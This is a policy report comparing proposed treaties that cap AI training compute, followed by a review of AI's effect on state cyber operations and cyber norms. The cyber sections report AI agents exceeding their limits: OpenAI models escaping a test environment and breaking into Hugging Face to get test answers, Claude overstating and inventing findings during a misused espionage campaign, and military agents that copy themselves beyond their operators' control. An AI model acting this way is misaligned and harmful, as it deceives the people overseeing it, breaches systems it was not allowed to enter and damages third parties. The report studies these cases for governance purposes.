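Limits on advanced AI, whether set by the Security Council or a new treaty, would need a text that specifies which work is too dangerous, who decides, and what happens to states that refuse to join. Researchers and campaigners have written several such texts since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most would regulate a model once its training passed a set amount of computation. The proposals differ more on who makes the decisions and how members treat non-members.

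The proposals seldom use the term "high-level machine intelligence". Some refer to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly the same thing, and others to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A ban on superintelligence could allow machines that only match people, but the limits on training would probably prevent those machines as well as superintelligence.

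| Design | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Who decides | Penalty for breach | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Training above a global limit | Ban larger training runs and accept inspection | Member states, through the agency's board | Report to the UN Security Council, as in nuclear cases | Not bound, though members can refuse to sell them AI chips |
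| Certification of countries | Advanced training, large AI firms and large data centres | License all three under international minimum standards | An international organisation that audits countries | Loss of certification, and with it trade in AI products and chips | The same trade bans |
| Framework convention | Joining brings general duties; protocols set precise triggers | Cooperate at first, accept specific limits later | A conference of the parties | Whatever each protocol provides | Not bound, but may lose market access and shared benefits |
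| Conditional treaty | Large training runs trigger audits; unacceptable risk triggers a pause | Audit models and developers, and pause dangerous work | A network of public AI safety institutes | None specified for states | No special rule, but the United States and China must join |
| Ban on superintelligence | Training above set limits, and certain research | Stop both, and declare large groups of AI chips | A council of the United States and China | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, force | No AI chips, and the same risk of force |

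### Training compute as a legal threshold

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until developers have trained it, so most drafts set limits on training compute instead. For today's language models, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

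A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this in about two weeks, if the chips ran at half their rated speed for low-precision arithmetic.

Most of the drafts set far lower limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the lowest, at 10²¹ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that developers should need a licence above 10²⁴. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by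 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴.

| Limit in FLOP | Where it appears | What happens above it | How many times over the limit the example is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Global cap | 120,000 |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues' draft | Inspectors must approve the training | 12,000 |
| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty | Only a joint laboratory may train | 1,200 |
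| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues' draft | Ban | 120 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' proposal | Licence | 120 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Duties on systemic risk | 12 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's treaty | Ban for everyone | 4.8 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | Report to the US government | 1.2 |

The rule counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many large models use only some of theirs. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth as much but still six times the threshold for a ban in Scher and colleagues' draft. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under that threshold. Experts also disagree about whether a threshold should include later training and the computing a model uses to answer questions, both of which can make it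 more capable.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, developers could match the example model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in under four and a half years. All the main drafts therefore let someone revise the threshold, and some experts favor revising it every couple of months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that hidden chips would be the first thing inspectors could no longer find as the threshold fell.

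Few governments have put such a number into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only the EU and South Korea combine a legal definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. Most of the others use a written description, which goes out of date more slowly than a number but leaves more room for argument about which models it covers.

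### An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot punish states, but its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, expressed support for a similar body for AI.

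Miotti and Wasil took several provisions of their proposed treaty from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the compute limit, and a new organisation would handle monitoring, enforcement and research. In a companion paper, Miotti and Wasil proposed that only a multinational consortium should train models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Critics often object that this design would entrench the advantage of the leading states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons, a division many governments have long resented. An AI agency could create a similar division if the United States and China kept their best existing models while nobody else was allowed to catch up. Supporters can reply that a compute limit, unlike the nuclear treaty, would also bind the leading states,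 and that a joint laboratory could share its results. This only partly answers the objection, because the states that were ahead when the limit took effect would still have the best models.

Trager and colleagues raise a different problem. The nuclear powers had a reason to support the IAEA because they all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but the leading AI states are competing with each other. Each would worry that international inspectors might pass on its companies' secrets, as states are already believed to have learned nuclear secrets through IAEA inspectors.

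### Certification of countries

Trager and colleagues would leave inspecting companies to national regulators. A new International AI Organization would audit the regulators, checking whether each country had adopted minimum standards in its law and could enforce them. One version of these standards would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

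International aviation already separates auditing from enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how each country supervises its airlines but has little power to punish a country that supervises them badly. The United States can enforce the organization's standards by banning a country's airlines from its airports if that country's supervision falls short.

For AI, the penalty would be a loss of trade. If State E had no licensing law, certified countries would refuse to import its AI products or any other goods that contain its AI. A carmaker in a certified country would also lose those markets if it put State E's software in its vehicles. Certified countries would also stop selling State E the chips it needs to train new models.

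Countries would have to write these bans into their own laws before they could be certified. This addresses a familiar weakness of treaties, where each member hopes another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Here the punishment happens by default, and a government has to make an effort to avoid it. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a very large market left, others might follow until little of the system remained. It is hard to imagine most countries refusing all goods that contain American or Chinese AI.

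State E could also complain to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally prohibit import bans but make exceptions for protecting human life and essential security. The certifying states would have a reasonable defence if they applied the same standard to everyone. In practice, customs officers might struggle to tell which AI a company had used to design a product.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect progress on governing military AI to be slower and harder. They hope methods developed to regulate companies will later help regulate armed forces. Excluding military AI makes agreement easier, but a government could avoid the rules by moving its most advanced project into the defence ministry.

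One proposed international organisation would have a board that is meant to reduce the advantage of the countries leading in AI. Those countries would have reserved seats, as on the IAEA's board, but the list would change as others caught up. Countries without advanced AI would also be represented. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor their firms, which would cost them less than building a regulator. The organisation might not need a treaty, since states set up the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe without one.

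### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention lets states agree on general aims first and negotiate the difficult details later in separate treaties called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals for such a convention on AI. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue that separate treaties on each AI problem could fragment the law into agreements with different members and conflicting rules, while one convention could cover safety, research, standards and benefit-sharing together. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols. Under their plan, only an international laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

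Environmental law offers both a good and a bad precedent. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that were destroying it. States adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, which the United States never ratified, did not take effect until 2005. If negotiations on AI moved as slowly as those on climate, a company could build high-level machine intelligence before states agreed on what "tolerable" meant.

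Villalobos and Maas accept that a convention could be too broad. They would list the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each, and set up the institution and its means of verification in the convention itself. A timetable helps, but it does not oblige states to agree. Protocols can also bring back the fragmentation the convention was meant to prevent, because states may join some and reject others.

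Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick are less worried about fragmentation. They expect different groups of states to join different initiatives, as they have on climate change, and think that non-binding agreements could lead to firmer ones. This is probably closer to what governments are doing now. Such an arrangement works well enough for technical standards, but a limit on the most dangerous training fails if a developer can move to a country outside the group.

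### A treaty that waits for danger signs

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an article for TIME. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree in advance on what to do once AI came too close to escaping human control. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists that developers promise specific measures if tests find particular dangerous abilities.

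Making the treaty conditional on a warning sign has a political advantage, because people who disagree about the danger can agree to the same text. The article quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who compared worrying about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". If LeCun is right, the condition will not be met for a long time, and the treaty will impose little burden.

Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a list of provisions. Training above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. Public AI safety institutes would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. If they were not satisfied that the risk was acceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would make no exception for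 an international laboratory.

The weak point of these proposals is their reliance on testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Evaluations do not clearly prove that a system is dangerous either. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but passing does not show that a model can. He suggests designing tests that would convince sceptical officials, such as a controlled trial of whether an AI system helps untrained people carry out the work. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to prove safety, as would the strictest reading of the precautionary principle.

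"Unacceptable risk" is also vague, and the provisions do not settle what happens if the American institute finds a model too dangerous and its Chinese counterpart disagrees. States could address this by listing specific findings in an annex, for example that a model has copied itself to an outside computer without permission. A short, specific list would leave less to argue about but would miss dangers nobody had foreseen.

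Scher and colleagues argue against waiting at all, because once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, governments must control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones. They say this would be much more intrusive than controlling training alone.

### The 2025 draft agreement to ban superintelligence

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published the most detailed of these texts in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles and leaves many technical details to annexes that governments would write later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

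Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or allow anyone on its territory to do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". On its own, this definition would be almost useless, because nobody could safely test whether a system met it. But Article II also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would only have to prove that unauthorised training had exceeded a numerical limit.

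Article IV forbids training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It also forbids additional training, known as post-training, with more than 10²³ FLOP, and this lower limit applies to any training of models that existed before the agreement. Training with more than 10²² FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, even in other countries, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission.

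These limits would stop much work that was ordinary in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. The articles do not specify whether several rounds of post-training on the same model count together, which may be a loophole. A developer might split 5 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training into ten runs, each below the post-training limit, although inspectors would have to approve each one.

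Article V would require each party to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored buildings within 120 days. A hobbyist with a few chips would not break this rule by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their low-precision speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so someone using them to cheat would need a little over seven days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

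The draft agreement allows fairly wide exceptions. Companies could keep their chips and continue running their existing models. The agreement's technical body could authorise larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks but no exemption, which makes the draft much broader than the Council of Europe's convention or the EU AI Act.

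Article VIII restricts research because a limit on computing alone would fail as algorithms improved. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across undeclared sites, and more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

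That line would be hard to draw, since a method that helps a model design drugs may also help it do other things. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the draft as its example but takes no position on where the line should be. Scher and colleagues propose a standing body that would answer researchers' questions and change the categories when necessary. This is practical, but work that scientists began legally could later become an offence.

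The draft concentrates on training partly because the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research very much on their own. That assumption has weakened, because by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading developers. An agreement signed now would probably also need rules on running existing models.

### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would be the first members of the draft's Executive Council, and they could admit others. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could block any decision. It appoints the head of the technical body, who can tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency. Treaty amendments normally bind only the states that accept them, but the draft's amendments take effect once the Council agrees to them, so two governments could change the obligations of every other party.

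Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies, and argue that a small council can react quickly. They expect other states to join for security and continued access to AI chips. Speed is useful in a field that changes every few months, but a state with no vote on its own future obligations has good reason to hesitate to join. Amendments could also require the approval of, say, half the parties without slowing the emergency powers.

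The veto is also a problem in the most important case, a suspected secret project. If China suspected the United States of running one, it could request a short-notice inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the United States, as a member, could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services and on the threat of how the other might respond.

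### Force against states that refuse

If the Council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up its AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement could take "Protective Actions", including cyber operations to sabotage the work and military strikes on data centres. These would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the Council would review them. The article would apply equally to states that never joined.

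This is the legally weakest part of the draft. It invokes the right of self-defence, which many governments accept covers an imminent armed attack as well as an actual one. Training a model is neither, even if it might lead to something worse. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. Two governments therefore cannot make it lawful to bomb a third by agreeing not to call it aggression.

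The parties could ask the Security Council to authorise force, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto the request. The draft mentions this route only as one of the steps to try first if there is time. The precedents it cites include Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes act in this way, but many lawyers considered the 2025 strikes illegal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

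Scher and colleagues reply that states would probably use force anyway if they believed their survival was at stake, so it is better to write down the conditions for doing so. The article forbids annexation and regime change, and requires a public statement of what would make the attack stop. But its instruction to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" is looser than international humanitarian law, which would still apply in full in an armed conflict.

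Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Leaving the agreement, and starting it

The draft has no end date. A party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula that appears in several arms control treaties. During those months it would have to destroy its large groups of AI chips or place them under the Council's control, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. A government that wanted to leave because it no longer trusted the others would be unlikely to give up its chips first.

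*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest precedent. START had a fifteen-year limit, with an option to extend, and a party could leave with six months' notice. A time limit may make signing easier because no government has to commit permanently, but everyone would also know when the race could start again.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason to expect trouble much sooner. In Gan's economic model of a pause between two rivals, available computing power keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These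 figures depend on the example's assumptions and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. But the model does support letting the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, a power in Article VI of MIRI's draft that might otherwise look excessive.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the full text, and describe a hypothetical series of smaller steps towards it. In an early step, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, including power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. They would later disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other in confidence and give notice of very large training runs.

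## How much AI has changed cyber operations, and whether norms restrain states

A promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals would be useful only if AI makes such attacks more dangerous and states keep such promises. There is far more evidence about AI's effect on cyberattacks than there was a year ago, but most of it comes from the companies that build the models or from tests on networks built for testing. The evidence about whether states keep such promises is older and harder to interpret.

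### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days investigating it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group behind it tried to break into the systems of about thirty organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter post of the same name (2025). For example, they decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, and which data to take.

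Claude worked much faster than its operators could have. At its busiest, it often made several requests a second. Anthropic first published a figure of thousands a second and corrected it the next day. In one example, Claude worked on an operation for one to four hours, and people spent two to ten minutes on it.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Some passwords it reported did not work, and some "secret" information was already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

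These errors may matter more to lawyers than the speed, because the people who approved each step relied on Claude's own reports. If an army used a similar tool in wartime, an officer might approve an attack because the tool wrongly reported that a server belonged to a military base. A person would have made the decision, but without really verifying the target.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" but did not publish its evidence for the attribution. It inferred Claude's share of the work from request volumes and patterns of activity, so the figure is a rough estimate of effort. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available security tools, which suggests AI mainly saved it labour.

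### What official testers have measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. In its 2026 evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier.

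AISI also builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get through them by itself. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's May 2026 results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The same model completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

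These test networks are easier to attack than a well-run bank's. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A small water company with no security staff may be closer to these conditions, so the results are probably more worrying for such organisations.

AISI has also estimated how quickly models are improving, based on the length of the tasks (in human expert time) that they complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, which raises growth from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding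 past earlier projections*.

Companies describe the same trend in stronger terms. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its most powerful cyber functions, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful, but holding back part of a product reduces sales, which makes OpenAI's assessment somewhat easier to believe.

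### How quickly other people get the same abilities

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's users or close their accounts. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as a closed model from November 2025.

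*Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap is still narrowing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

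If open-weight models lagged by seven months, they would have matched Mythos Preview's April 2026 performance by about November. However, AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match such a large jump.

Open-weight models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with the older closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which did not get as far. Epoch AI found in late October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on flaws in Firefox after the developers had published fixes but before users received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

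In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict these abilities to well-meaning users, and he agrees. The measured lag supports him for abilities that are several months old, but companies can still restrict the newest ones for a while.

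### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps messages and files secret by relying on mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a cryptographic signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

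In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new US standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they intend to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They are not publishing their methods.

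The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

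No publicly reported cyber operation has used these findings, so they are evidence of what AI can discover but not yet of what states do with such discoveries. In the most likely use, a state would copy encrypted files today and read them in 2028. This is spying, which no general rule of international law prohibits. The UN norm on reporting software flaws is also a poor fit, because no single company can repair the mathematics, and everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it. A government that learns of such a weakness before others has no clear legal duty to warn them.

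### Where a difference of degree strains the law

Some of the scholars at the November 2025 workshop thought that AI made cyber operations different in degree but not in kind. The evidence since then mostly supports them on the effects of operations. The group that misused Claude stole information, as spies have long done. The Lieber Institute's report of the workshop describes a separate case in which North Korean hackers allegedly used ChatGPT to forge South Korean military identity cards, which is an old kind of fraud done with a better forgery. Even uncontrolled spread has happened without AI. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread far beyond its apparent targets in Ukraine and disabled companies around the world.

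But some legal rules depend on how many people an operation needs and how much time they have. A person who spends ten minutes on four hours of an agent's work can approve the general direction but cannot examine much of it. That makes it harder to fulfill the legal duties to verify targets and call off an attack that is going wrong.

Cheaper access to capable AI models affects how the rules on attribution are applied. The rules require showing that a state controlled a group, and in practice investigators often treat great skill as a clue that a state was involved. Skill is a weaker clue when anyone with suitable hardware can run a model that was close to the best in the world a few months earlier.

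An accident in July 2026 bears on both spread and attribution. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards reduced. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. On 16 July it disclosed the intrusion, still without knowing the source, and reported it to the police. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the intruders were its own models. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI calls this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

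OpenAI had asked these models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so the accident is weak evidence about how an agent with ordinary safeguards would behave. It is better evidence about attribution, because ten days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's confirmation, and a military that had lost control of an agent would have much less reason to disclose it. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic discovered the operation through its own service, which it could not have done if the hackers had run their own copy of a model.

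### Automated retaliation

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. The mistake did little harm because people had time to correct it before anyone retaliated.

Critics of the present law fear that automated defences would remove that time. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that scholars have concentrated on AI weapons used during wars and neglected AI's part in starting them. They think a machine could, for example, start a conflict by responding automatically to a cyberattack. People might allow this partly because they mistake a system's fluent output for judgement.

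*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes how escalation could begin with a purely defensive act. A system protecting an electricity grid detects apparently malicious commands and, within milliseconds, isolates part of the network, reroutes traffic and blocks suspicious sources abroad. These steps may be sensible for the grid but disrupt a neighbouring country's systems before any official in either country knows about the problem. To reduce the risk, the paper proposes limits on what such systems may do alone, thresholds at which a person must step in, records for later audit, and cross-border coordination.

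The paper concedes that defences able to choose freely among responses are still largely conceptual. Grid operators today normally forbid automated systems from changing safety-critical equipment without human permission. The paper overstates the legal problem when it says that attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent, because the general rules of state responsibility do not require intent. A stronger point is that private companies would run most of these systems, so a victim might struggle to connect the harm to any state.

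The literature review *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* warns that AI could also make governments more likely to mistake spying for an attack, or to blame the wrong country in a fast-moving crisis. But the review relies mainly on the abstracts of fifteen articles, so it is evidence of what researchers expect rather than of what has happened.

### Military AI cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) warns about fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. It argues that such an agent could cause a catastrophe without being anywhere near superintelligent, because it could copy itself across the internet. Software that escapes its operators doesn't run out of fuel and ammunition, as a robot weapon soon would. If an agent spread its copies widely enough, defenders might never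 be sure that they had found them all.

They acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence of anyone deploying a fully autonomous agent. They thought AI could already help with every stage of an operation but was weakest at deciding for itself what to do at the end. AISI's 2026 results make this gap look smaller, since models have now completed long simulated attacks alone. But the simulations had no defenders, and a real power company would defend itself.

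Dubber and Lazar's argument also assumes that states would want such a weapon enough to field it before testing it properly. They suggest that a small country might build a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. But a dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and they later point out that disclosing a cyber weapon's methods ruins it, because defenders fix the flaws it uses. A state could announce the weapon without giving details, but its enemies might not believe it. The weapon would also need constant upkeep as foreign networks changed, and each update would risk exposing it.

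The assumption about copying is also uncertain. Dubber and Lazar note that the WannaCry and NotPetya programs did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although they could not adapt to what they found. But each was only a few hundred kilobytes, which helped it spread. A capable AI model is vastly larger and needs powerful chips to run. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could install itself fully only on suitable machines and leave small programs elsewhere. They accept that running one model across many distant computers would be slow and unreliable, but regard this as an engineering problem that a rich state could solve within a few years.

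Such a catastrophe therefore seems possible but not especially likely in the near future. A milder version, in which an agent escapes its operators' control and damages something they never meant to affect, requires far fewer assumptions, and the Hugging Face accident resembles its early stages.

Dubber and Lazar do not think a ban would help much. Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, inspectors could hardly verify a ban, and the rogue states and criminals most willing to take risks would ignore it. A ban might also make defenders complacent. They would rather stop such tools from spreading, develop defences against them, and keep manual controls and paper records in essential services. Still, one of their recommendations, that governments should not give these agents to proxy groups, would make a reasonable legal rule, because the states it restrains already have the agents and have their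 own reasons to accept it.

### Damage without redress

Civilians have little chance of compensation after a cyber operation, whether or not the operation uses AI. NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck. Merck eventually settled with its insurers, who had argued that their policies excluded acts of war. Russia denied responsibility and paid nothing. Companies without good insurance bore the loss themselves.

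A new treaty would not necessarily have changed this. Many lawyers already considered NotPetya unlawful under one reading or another of existing law, but the victims had no court that could hear a claim against Russia and make it pay. A binding rule on AI agents would leave victims in the same position unless it also created a claims body or a compensation fund.

### What holds states back without new law

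Many political scientists think that states avoid the worst cyberattacks mainly because launching them would harm their own interests. Joseph Nye, an American scholar of international relations, identified four restraints: the threat of punishment, good defences, the harm an attacker would do to its own interests, and norms that make an attack costly to its reputation. For example, a Chinese attack on American banks would damage an economy that buys Chinese goods and might provoke retaliation.

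The record from before capable AI fits this view fairly well. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found publicly known cyber conflict between only 20 of them, most of it not very severe. The UN did not endorse its eleven norms until 2015, so the norms cannot explain that restraint. In a survey experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. This is some evidence against the fear that cyber operations easily lead to war.

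Self-interest seems to keep states from causing damage much better than it keeps them from preparing to cause it. In 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently without using it to cause disruption. Deterrence may explain the lack of disruption, but it gave the hackers little reason to give up their access.

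The older evidence also comes from operations that people controlled. A system that retaliates by itself will do so even if the public is slow to demand it. A threat of punishment deters only if the victim can identify the attacker. If AI makes attribution harder, it weakens deterrence as well as the law, so people who trust deterrence cannot assume that past restraint will continue.

### Whether states keep cyber norms

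On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the eleven UN norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russia's military intelligence service for the attack. Russia had helped to write the norms, including the one on critical infrastructure.

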